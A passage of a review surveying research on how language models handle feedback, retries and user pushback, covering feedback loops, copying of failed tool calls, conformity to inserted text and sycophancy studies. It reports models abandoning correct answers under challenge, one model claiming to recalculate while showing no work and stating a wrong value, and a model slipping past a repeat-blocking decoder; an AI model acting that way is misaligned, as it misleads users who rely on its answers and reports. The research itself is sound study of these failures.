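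If all 25 answers have already failed, the software submits one of them anyway, a weakness of the filter that matters most for very consistent models. A model that produces something new only 1% of the time would hit this problem in 78% of rounds. The remaining multiple-choice failures suggest that this happened. Ten different letters would have covered every option on any of these tests, so in some rounds on the unsolved questions, the 25 draws must have contained no readable letter that the solver hadn't already tried.

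### What the confidence test measured

If a model resists feedback because it is sure of its answer, confident first answers should be harder to correct. *Feedback Friction* reports no significant correlation between confidence and final accuracy for Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on five-digit multiplication, and lists overconfidence among the causes it rules out. Its measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the first answer:

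confidence = exp( (1/N) Σₜ ln pₜ )

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t.

This confidence measure is a poor substitute for agreement between runs. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, so its confidence is 0.990. If the one token that decides the result has a probability of only 0.4, the confidence falls only to 0.986, although repeated runs may now disagree more often than not. Confidence can also be low when runs agree, because a model that can word a solution in many ways gives each wording a low probability, even if they all lead to the same number.

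The results on other datasets were also less uniform than the paper's summary implies. On GPQA, Scout improved most on questions where its confidence was moderate. On MMLU and MMLU Pro, the less confident questions improved somewhat more, and on TriviaQA the gains varied without a pattern. Gains are hard to compare across these groups because confident answers are right more often to begin with. A group whose accuracy rises from 40% to 80% gains 40 points and one that rises from 90% to 95% gains 5, but the loop has corrected 67% of the errors in the first group and 50% in the second. The share of errors corrected would have been a better outcome to test.

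Four of the five solvers also ran at temperature 0, which hides much of the difference between model A and model B. Greedy decoding doesn't fully explain the plateaus, because Claude with extended thinking ran at temperature 1 and levelled off too. But one greedy answer per question isn't enough to show that consistency is harmless, and the null result on token probabilities doesn't settle the question either.

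### Editing the answer itself

If the rejected answer in the context holds a solver back, one remedy is to remove it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a method in *In-Place Feedback* in which the user edits the model's answer directly, correcting the faulty sentence and deleting whatever followed from it. This removes the mistake from the context, and the model continues writing from there.

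In most of the experiments, GPT-5-mini played the user. It was shown the right answer, wrote a critique, and then used the critique to edit the model's answer. For comparison, Choi and colleagues also sent the critique as an ordinary message. In a third condition, they sent the edited answer as a message and kept the whole conversation. The table shows accuracy after nine rounds of feedback. Starting scores on GPQA are low because the questions were asked without answer options.

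| Model and test | First answer | Critique as a message | Edited answer as a message | Edit in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-hard | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, MATH-hard | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

The third condition is important because the editor does part of the solver's work. A solver that gets an ordinary critique has to find and repair the faulty sentence itself, but an edited answer already contains the repair. On GPQA, sending the edited answer as a message produced most of the improvement, so much of the benefit there came from the repair. For Qwen on MATH-hard, sending it as a message produced no improvement, and the whole gain came from dropping the old conversation and continuing from the corrected text.

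Only about 41% of GPT-5-mini's edits on MATH-hard were appropriate in the cases that Choi and colleagues checked, so a careful human editor might get better results.

Choi and colleagues studied individual corrections using ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver fills a grid from clues about who lives in which house. A program checked every cell and listed up to four wrong ones per round, along with the correct values. With ordinary feedback, models kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one round to the next. But they became less likely to fix the cells the program listed, and by the later rounds they fixed fewer than 10% of the wrong cells it hadn't listed.

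Some of that decline would happen anyway, because the hardest cells are left at the end. To separate the two effects, Choi and colleagues regenerated each answer from a shorter context that held only the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback. Compared with the shorter context, the full conversation helped models keep correct cells but made Gemma and Llama less likely to fix wrong cells that the feedback didn't name. Its effect on the named cells varied by model.

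Editing in place also worked better than ordinary feedback when the message only ruled out a value ("the name of House 1 is not Alice"), which is little more than telling the model that one cell is wrong.

### Retries guided by a jury of models

The feedback so far came from a writer or a program that had the right answer. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used four models that had no answer key to look for faulty steps in another model's reasoning. The solver, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, produced 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, and 80% of these 1,920 solutions had the right final answer.

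The jury found at least one defect in 372 of the 384 wrong solutions, but also in 505 of the 1,536 right ones. Some of those 505 may have contained real flaws in reasoning but still reached the right number. The solver then retried all 877 flagged solutions under two conditions. In one, the feedback identified only the flagged steps. In the other, it also described each defect and its severity.

| Result of one retry | Step numbers only | With diagnosis and severity |
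|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 146 of 372 (39%) | 181 of 372 (49%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 27 of 505 (5%) | 18 of 505 (4%) |
| Accuracy on all 1,920 solutions | 86.2% | 88.5% |

The diagnosis seems to have raised retry accuracy by 4.1 points, averaged over problems (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6.1). Part of the gain may come from more retries reaching an answer at all. Wang and colleagues counted a retry as wrong if it contained no readable number, which happened 49 times with step numbers only and 27 times with the diagnosis. That difference of 22 retries could account for up to half of the 44 additional right answers.

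Neither condition shows how much feedback helped compared with trying again. If all 30 problems had been equally hard for the solver, a fresh attempt would have corrected about 80% of its wrong answers, far more than either kind of feedback did. If the solver had always solved 24 of the problems and never solved the other 6, a fresh attempt would have corrected none. The true rate for a fresh attempt lies between these, and Wang and colleagues could estimate it from the 64 solutions they already had for each problem.

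### Does the model need a verdict or a reason?

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) asked six models whether causal claims were valid. Each question had a tempting wrong answer that treated a correlation as a cause. When a model answered incorrectly, it received either the question "Are you sure this is correct?" or a critique that named the flaw, such as an overlooked common cause.

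GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% of its wrong answers after the bare question and 91% after the critique. GPT-5.2 corrected 25% and 78%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected about 90% or more in both cases. Chang and Geng call the pattern in GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 "epistemic stubbornness" and suggest that models that reason more heavily build justifications that they give up only in response to a reasoned objection.

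However, the critique came with a statement that the model's answer was wrong, which gives away the answer to a yes/no question. "Are you sure?" came with no such statement. In a later run in April 2026, Chang and Geng separated the verdict from the reasons. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model corrected.

| Message | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 93.8% |
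| Verdict alone | 81.8% | 84.5% |
| Verdict and the benchmark's own critique | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Critique written by GPT-4o, no verdict | 55.9% | 93.1% |
| Verdict and a critique written by GPT-4o | 84.7% | 91.4% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, being told that an answer was wrong added 28 or 29 points, and the reasons added only 2 to 8. But both models also abandoned about 30% of their right answers when told, without reasons, that those answers were wrong.

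GPT-5.2's resistance had disappeared by April, but that run is hard to interpret. Its first answers were wrong on about 99% of the questions, up from 3.7% in February with the same prompt and scoring. Chang and Geng suspect that the service had changed and advise against comparing the two runs. GPT-4 Turbo's results were also unstable. After "Are you sure?", it corrected 31% of its errors in February and 54% in April, but only 5% on a larger set of questions. These results give little reason to think that stubbornness is a fixed trait of either model.

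The results are also compatible with those of *Feedback Friction*, where explanations on AIME and GPQA added 7 to 33 points over a verdict. A verdict doesn't reveal the answer on those tests, so an explanation has more to add.

### Agreement before the loop, and gains after it

A direct test of models A and B would sample each question repeatedly, compute the agreement score, and run the feedback loop to see whether errors that appear in every sample are harder to correct. None of these four studies reports that comparison.

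*Feedback Friction* comes closest to testing the effect of consistency. It sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 on four of the tasks and grouped the questions by how often the model was right. Groups with a higher success rate before the loop also finished higher, but the amount they improved followed no consistent pattern. However, success rate doesn't measure whether the wrong answers agreed with each other. Researchers could check this using the same 100 answers, or the 64 solutions per problem that Wang and colleagues collected, together with the results of the retries.

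Chang and Geng provide a hint that a model can repeat an answer across runs and still abandon it when questioned in conversation. On 170 questions that GPT-4 Turbo had got wrong, a majority vote among three samples gave the right answer 31% of the time, so resampling usually reproduced the error. Asking "Are you sure?" corrected 53% of the same errors. So on at least 22% of the questions, the model gave up a wrong answer that had won the vote. This result comes from one older model on yes/no questions.

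Most of the models in these experiments are old. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* all date from April 2025 or earlier, and Choi and colleagues tested only open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Nemotron 3 Super, the newest solver, left about half of its flagged errors uncorrected after one retry with a diagnosis. The earlier solvers had up to ten rounds, so the results don't show whether newer models take correction better. None of the four studies used GPT-6 or Claude Fable models as solvers.

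## How an earlier answer in the context affects the next one

GPT-4 Turbo usually repeated its errors in fresh samples but abandoned many of them when a user questioned them. Conversely, a model whose answers vary across fresh samples can repeat itself in a feedback loop, because the context contains its earlier answer.

A model may repeat its earlier answer because it copies from the context. *Feedback That Backfires* cites earlier research on induction heads, components of a language model that match the current text to an earlier passage and raise the probability of whatever followed it there. If the transcript contains "My answer is: b" and the model has just written "My answer is:" again, an induction head would raise the probability of "b". Another possibility is that the model treats its earlier answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

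### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models for the latitudes of cities, with two options per question. They then sent a second prompt that repeated the question, added advice from another model and asked for a final answer. They varied three things in this prompt:

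- They either left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".
- The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer replaced with "xx".
- The prompt put the adviser's accuracy at anything from 50% to 100%.

The adviser was fictional, so the experimenters could choose its answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations, at temperature 1.

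Averaged over all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. In the cases without any advice, which are closest to plain repeated sampling, Gemma changed none of its visible answers and, judging from the averages, about 12% of its hidden ones. GPT-4o, on a harder set of questions, changed 35.2% of its hidden answers and 0.7% of its visible ones.

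Asking a model the same question again in the same conversation is therefore a poor substitute for repeated sampling. It also hides which answers were close to guesses. Without advice, Gemma changed its low-confidence answers more often than its high-confidence ones when its first answer was hidden, but it kept every answer when the first was visible.

### Copying or commitment

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the answer letter visible in the transcript. They gave it a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases but its real answer in only 8.8%, so it must have been processing the question again. But the task was very easy, so the result doesn't rule out that Gemma tends to copy when it is unsure.

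Another experiment tested whether text in the prompt outweighs what a model learned in training. The experimenters invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the earlier answer were both in the context. Gemma still changed fewer answers when it could see its first one (17.2%) than when it could not (33.2%).

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 31.3% of hidden answers and 33.2% of visible ones, and the difference was not significant. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer because the answer is its own, and they compare this to *choice-supportive bias*, people's tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. However, the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no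 such warning about Gemma's own answer, so the warning may partly explain why the effect disappeared.

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models and found that they may evaluate options in ways that support their initial choices. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, links the confidence that models state in words more closely to commitment than to correctness.

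### Why visible answers still give way

When an earlier answer is in the context, a model is less likely to change it unprompted, but an objection can still make it do so. The table shows how often four models changed their answer when the adviser disagreed.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
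| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o hardly ever changed a visible answer when nobody objected, and changed most of them when the adviser did.

To judge whether the models changed too readily, Kumaran and colleagues compared their confidence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the model's confidence in its answer is c and an adviser with accuracy q picks the other option. The confidence afterwards should be

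c′ = c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q]

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B responded to opposing advice by changing its confidence by 2.58 times the Bayesian amount on average. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A change 2.58 times as large would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch. When the advice supported its answer, Gemma changed its confidence by close to the right amount (1.1 times).

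By Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's actual switching point was much higher:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch below this confidence, by Bayes' rule | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information, yet in the 50% row Gemma still switched more often than not when its confidence was below 77%.

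The two errors partly cancelled when the first answer was visible. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B's final confidence was on average 0.30 below the Bayesian value with its answer hidden and 0.09 above it with its answer visible. GPT-4o's was still 0.25 too low with its answer visible. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran and colleagues describe the errors as competing mechanisms and report that both occur in reasoning tasks as well as factual questions.

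### How a failed call makes itself more likely

An agent's transcript usually keeps a failed tool call along with its error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026) measures whether this record makes the failed call less likely, as it should. Its measure is the *corrective gain*:

G = ln π(a | C) − ln π(a | C, a, error)

Here a is the failed call, C is the context before the attempt, and π is the probability that the model writes exactly that call. A positive gain means the record made the call less likely. Gain is measured in nats, and each nat changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7.

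The experiment also replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. This splits the change into two parts, which add up to −G:

copying term = ln π(a | C, a, neutral) − ln π(a | C)

meaning term = ln π(a | C, a, error) − ln π(a | C, a, neutral)

The copying term is the effect of having the failed call in the transcript, and the meaning term is the effect of learning that it failed. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the copying term was 9.91 nats and the meaning term was 4.00, so the gain was −13.91. Even the error message made the failed call more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again to explain the problem.

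The gain was negative for all six models tested on simulated office tools. It averaged −17.38 nats, or roughly one nat per token, and copying accounted for 83% of it. The next table gives the result as the probability of the failed call when the candidates are that call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The last column shows how often greedy decoding would have produced exactly the failed call, which it never did before the failure.

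| Model | Probability before | Probability after | Exact repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

The average hides large differences. Almost all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models.

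Copying also made the correct call more likely, because the two calls shared most of their text, but only by 4.3 nats. Copying therefore raised the failed call's probability relative to the correct one. In a second environment, three of the models repaired short Python programs and received real error messages from the interpreter. The gain was again about −1 nat per token. The error messages did push the models slightly away from the failed program, but copying had a larger effect.

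#### What changed the effect and what didn't

Rewriting the error message barely changed the probability that the model would repeat the failed call, whether the new message gave only an error category or a detailed hint that named the right argument. Quoting the failed call a second time inside the message roughly doubled that probability. Recording the same failure twice instead of once raised it about 28-fold.

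An explicit instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on the probability either. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the average effect and cut exact repeats to 2% or less in every model. A note saying only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text. The description may still help the model find the right call.

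#### How far the result reaches

All six models are tiny by current standards, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Within each family, the effect was weaker in the larger models. If that trend continued, the effect would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time shifts that estimate to between 20 and 79 billion, and *Feedback That Backfires* argues against relying on it.

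The nearest evidence from larger models is indirect. The Llama models in *Feedback Friction*, which had at least 70 billion parameters, kept returning to options the checker had rejected. They may have been copying their earlier attempts, which were all in the context, or they may have had a strong initial preference for those options. An experimenter could separate these explanations by replacing the old answers with descriptions, as in the tool-call experiment.

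The experiment also created its failed calls artificially, by altering correct ones (for example, by dropping an argument), so the model was unlikely to generate most of them to begin with. In a real loop, the failed calls are ones the model was likely enough to generate, and a failure record could affect those differently.

### Four ways to handle a failed attempt

A second part of *Feedback That Backfires* examined mistakes that Qwen2.5-0.5B made itself. The model attempted 24 office tasks with greedy decoding and up to six steps each. Depending on the condition, the software kept failed calls, described them, deleted them, or kept them while blocking the model from writing the same text again. During decoding, the block rules out the token that would complete a call that has already failed.

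| Handling of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Keep both and block exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |

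Deleting the failed attempt caused by far the most repetition, because it restored the context that had produced the failure, and greedy decoding gives the same call every time the context is identical. The 80% repeat rate is close to the maximum, since the first of six identical failures doesn't count as a repeat. Sampling at a higher temperature would have allowed some variation.

This comparison also qualifies the paper's main claim. When the model had chosen the call itself, it repeated the failed call 31% of the time if the failure stayed in the transcript, compared with 80% if the failure was deleted. The record contained text to copy, but it also changed the context enough that the model usually tried something else.

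Reducing repetition didn't help the model finish more tasks. Blocking repeats left the number solved unchanged, and in one run the model got around the block by making the same bad call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Only the "do not repeat" instruction improved success, by four tasks out of 24, but its effect on repetition could not be distinguished from zero. With one small model and so few tasks, the ranking by success could easily change.

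### Text that nobody claims

Any answer in the context can influence the next one, even if the model didn't write it. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (July 2026), Hu and Qu tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. After a model answered, they inserted six unattributed lines that each gave the same wrong answer ("The answer is B") and asked again. The wrong answer was usually the model's second choice or the most likely of its wrong options.

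The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers when six lines in the context named another of the available options. They abandoned 19.7% when the six lines were neutral reminders, and 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Paraphrasing the lines that named another option hardly changed the rate (65.9%), but naming an option that didn't exist lowered it to 15.2%. The effect therefore depended more on having a plausible answer to move to than on the exact wording.

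Inserted text could also help. When the six lines gave the right answer, the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers, compared with 7.6% when only asked to double-check.

Repetition itself may not be the main cause. In a smaller test, two models abandoned 91.6% of their right answers after seeing a single line and 74.7% after seeing six identical lines. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines start to look like tampering. Framing mattered more. Attributing the text to a panel of experts raised the abandonment rate in the main test from 66.5% to 79.4%. In another two-model test, introducing it as an unrelated random string lowered the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. The models seem to have treated the text as evidence, though even text labelled as random had a large effect.

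In these tests, having its own correct answer still in the context did little to keep the model from abandoning it. GPT-4o similarly gave up visible answers when an adviser objected. These results are harder to reconcile with the Gemma experiment, where an answer credited to another model had little effect. However, Gemma was warned that the other model's accuracy was unknown and was often given competing advice.

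Models that changed to a wrong answer gave it an average probability of 92%. Repeated sampling from the altered context would therefore show high agreement on a wrong answer caused by the inserted text. To measure how consistent a model is on the question itself, an experimenter has to sample from a context without that text.

### What the old attempt costs on a retry

If failed attempts make later ones worse, estimates based on independent retries will be too optimistic. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, calculates the difference with the Context-Contaminated Restart Model. An attempt consists of T steps, and all of them have to succeed. The error rate per step is ε₀ in a clean context and rises to ε₁ once the context contains a failed attempt. The success chances of a clean attempt and a later one are then

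p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ

and the chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

For example, an agent with a 60% chance of success on each independent try would succeed within three tries 94% of the time. If a failure in the context halved its chance to 30% on each later try, it would succeed within three tries 80% of the time.

Yang applied the formula to a coding agent tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The agent solved 76.1% of them on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt were independent and had a 76.1% chance of success on every issue, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three attempts, 17.4 points more than it did. The formula matches the 81.2% if the agent's chance of success falls to 11.3% after a failure. If each attempt has eight steps, the error rate at each step is then about seven times higher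 than on the first attempt.

The match is not evidence for the model, because Yang chose p₁ to produce it. Uneven problem difficulty fits the results equally well without any contamination. If the agent has a 94% chance of solving each of 81% of the problems and no chance of solving the rest, independent retries also give 76.1% and 81.2%.

It is also unclear whether the failed attempts were in the context. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the source of the figures, describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but not what the agent could see of the earlier ones. In Yang's comparison data, even when two other agents retried from fresh contexts, assuming equal, independent chances overstated their success within five attempts by 37 and 35 points. Yang attributes those gaps to some tasks being harder than others. The 17.4-point shortfall therefore shows how wrong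 the simple assumption was, but not how much earlier attempts in the context contributed.

#### When to clear the context

Yang concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps, because Yang's model assumes that a failed attempt left in the context lowers the next one's chance of success. But the greedy agent in *Feedback That Backfires* repeated itself more after a clean restart. Consistency helps explain the difference, since greedy decoding tends to produce the same output from the same context.

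Suppose a model gives the rejected answer with probability R in fresh runs and the right one with probability p. A retry in a cleared context succeeds with probability p. If the model instead keeps the transcript and drops the rejected answer with probability d, the earlier calculation for excluding rejected answers gives it a success chance of

d × p / (1 − R)

This is greater than p whenever d is greater than 1 − R, so keeping the transcript is better if the model is more likely to drop its answer after the feedback than to give a different answer in a fresh run.

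If a model gives the rejected answer in 95% of fresh runs, that threshold is only 5%, so even weak feedback is probably worth keeping. If it does so in only 30%, the threshold is 70%, and a model that tends to repeat an answer it can see in the context would do better with a new conversation. With greedy decoding, R is close to 100%, so clearing the context gains almost nothing. The calculation leaves out explanations that point towards the right answer, which are a reason to keep the feedback. Software can often keep that information while removing the old answer's text, as with the short descriptions of failed calls.

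## When the feedback may be wrong: user challenges and self-review

The argument for keeping a rejected answer in the context relied on the rejection being correct. But a user asking "Are you sure?" may be questioning a correct answer, and a model reviewing its own work may find an error that isn't there. In these loops, the model has to change its wrong answers and keep its correct ones without being told which are which.

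Many studies report only the share of answers a model changes when challenged. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, and each changes 20 answers when a user objects to all 100. One corrects 20 mistakes and ends with 80 right, while the other abandons 20 right answers and ends with 40. Both changed 20% of their answers, so that number can't show whether a model is correctable. Experimenters have to report the correction rate and the abandonment rate separately.

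Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, and it initially answered 119 correctly. When told "I think that's wrong", the model abandoned 71 of its right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in two models, which abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong ones.

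### Do consistent answers survive a challenge?

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied models' tendency to go along with the user regardless of the truth. Unlike most studies of feedback, theirs measured how consistently each model answered across runs before applying any pressure. They gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short moral stories and asked each model 21 times per story whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable.

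They then replayed a transcript containing the story, one of the model's own answers, a single line from a user and a request for a final answer. A control transcript left out the user's line but was otherwise identical. The effect of a line is the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it. The study includes about 760,000 replays, counting those for a set of arithmetic problems.

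The user's line either stated the opposite opinion ("I'm fairly confident this was wrong") or disputed the answer without offering another ("I don't think your answer is right"). Huang and Zhang measured how evenly a model's 21 answers had split with

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of answers on one side. It is 0 if all 21 agree and approaches 1 as the split becomes even. They compared unanimous stories with those where u was at least 0.35, which means that at least 4 of the 21 answers were on the minority side.

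Models changed their answers to the divided stories much more often. The gap, pooled over ten models, was 39.7 percentage points for the stated opinion (95% confidence interval 34.8 to 44.8) and 36.5 points for the dispute (32.1 to 41.0). Nine of the ten models showed this gap in both cases. The exception, Claude Opus 5, didn't change its answers at any level of agreement. GPT-6 Astra, which was added too late for the pooled analysis, changed its usual answer in 2 of 24,000 replays.

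The stated opinion also shifted answers that had been unanimous. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 17.5 points on stories with unanimous answers, compared with 91.7 points on its ten most divided stories. Because most stories had unanimous answers, they accounted for 53% to 61% of the total effect in the three models that the stated opinion moved most. Some of those answers may not have been fully consistent, since a model could give a minority answer up to 13% of the time and still plausibly produce 21 matching runs.

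#### Returning to the usual answer

A model sometimes gives an answer that it rarely gives in other runs. When Huang and Zhang put such a minority answer in the transcript and added an opposing opinion from the user, nine of the ten models returned to their usual answer more often than in the control, by 33 to 77 points. They did so almost regardless of what the user said. When the user supported the minority answer, eight models switched back less often, but two GPT-5.6 models still dropped about 39% of the minority answers the user had endorsed.

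A challenge in a feedback loop can therefore work partly like a fresh sample. Almost any objection may help a model recover from an unusual mistake if its usual answer is right, but the same objection may make it abandon a correct answer it reached by chance if its usual answer is wrong.

#### Disagreement about which models yield

The ranking of the models changed with the type of challenge. The table shows the average movement across all stories, in percentage points.

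| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across the ten models, the rankings from opinion lines and dispute lines had an average correlation of −0.01. This lack of correlation is partly due to how the experimenters collected the final answer. When they asked a yes/no question instead of letting the model restate its verdict freely, the correlation rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on how they corrected for a shift towards "no" under pressure.

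The moral stories also have no ground truth, so none of these changes in answer counts as a correction or a mistake. When the model's own runs disagree about a story, deferring to a confident reader might even be reasonable.

#### A second test, with wrong suggestions

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, used questions that do have right answers. They sampled each model's answer to each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4), with ten answer options. In a separate conversation, they gave the model only four of those options and let it choose one. They then suggested a new option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to stay or switch. The table shows how often the models switched.

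| Questions | Seven-model average, unanimous runs | Seven-model average, varied runs | GPT-5.4, unanimous runs | GPT-5.4, varied runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

On average, the results followed the same pattern as the moral stories. Models switched answers more often when their original answers had varied, but they sometimes switched even when those answers had been unanimous. With 100 matching runs, the upper limit on the rate of a minority answer is only 3%, so hidden variation is a weaker explanation for the unanimous cases here. The size of the gap depended on the model. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of its unanimous economics questions and 77% of its varied ones, while Olmo 3.1 32B switched at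 almost equal rates on the treatment and business questions.

Guo and colleagues call switching answers after unanimous runs "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training. Their data don't establish this, because they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked that training. They also didn't record whether the first answer was right. Some switches replaced one wrong answer with another and did no harm.

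### Recomputing and giving in

The arithmetic task in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* makes it possible to distinguish a model correcting an error from one giving up a correct answer. The models had to track two counters through a series of additions and subtractions and state whether one of them ended above or below a threshold. Because only two verdicts are possible, a user who states the opposite one is right exactly when the model is wrong.

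After the stated opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, and after the dispute it did so 65 points more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, in contrast, gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones after the stated opinion. Huang and Zhang gave equal weight to problems that a model usually gets right and problems it usually gets wrong, so that a general return to the usual answer would cancel out.

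Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in only 15% of its replies when the user didn't challenge its answer, but in 70% to 91% after four of the six civil challenges. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculated replies reached the right verdict. When Haiku 4.5 showed no calculations after the user stated an opinion, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one transcript, it had correctly put a counter below the threshold of 93.5. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate carefully, but it showed no calculations and gave a final value of 94 when the true value was 87.

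The arithmetic test covered six models, and these two ran without extended thinking, so the contrast may not hold in other settings. Both models change many answers under pressure, so the share of answers changed would not alone show that Sonnet 4.6 mostly corrects errors while Haiku 4.5 gives up more right answers than wrong ones.

Written work can also make an error harder to fix. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answer with a full derivation that contained one corrupted step. Under the two dispute lines they tested, the model abandoned this wrong answer 29 and 41 percentage points less often than when the same wrong value and verdict appeared without a derivation. It still corrected the flawed derivation in 57% and 38% of replies, and abandoned a true one in only 6% and 4%. On a fresh set of problems, the results were too uncertain to confirm that a true derivation protects a correct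 answer.

### What the challenge contains

Sonnet 4.6 could check its arithmetic, but trivia offers little to recompute. Tran found that on trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B mostly followed whatever answer the user supplied.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers abandoned (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
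| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The model accepted the user's right answer in 70% of the cases where its own was wrong, and gave up its own right answer in 65% of the cases where the user gave a wrong one. It seems to have had little ability to tell true feedback from false. In 10 cases, the model's answer was scored as changing from right to wrong after the user stated the right answer. These are probably mostly scoring errors, as Tran found with a similar message.

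All 81 wrong answers remained after one request to answer again. Asking repeatedly until the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. However, Tran used greedy decoding, so a fresh chat was almost certain to repeat the first answer, which makes that result less informative. Stating the right answer on the third turn corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

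Tran then replaced the helpful user with a search program that inserted one sentence from a reference document. Across four models, a sentence containing the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, compared with 2% to 12% for a sentence without it. Sentences without the answer also made the models abandon up to 70% of their right answers. Feedback from an accurate document can therefore still mislead a model.

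#### Arguments for a wrong answer

An explained challenge gives the model reasons as well as an answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) instructed models to write arguments for wrong options on a general-knowledge test. In a fresh session, they asked a model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it one of these arguments and asked again. They didn't tell the model that a user disagreed, so that they could isolate the effect of the argument.

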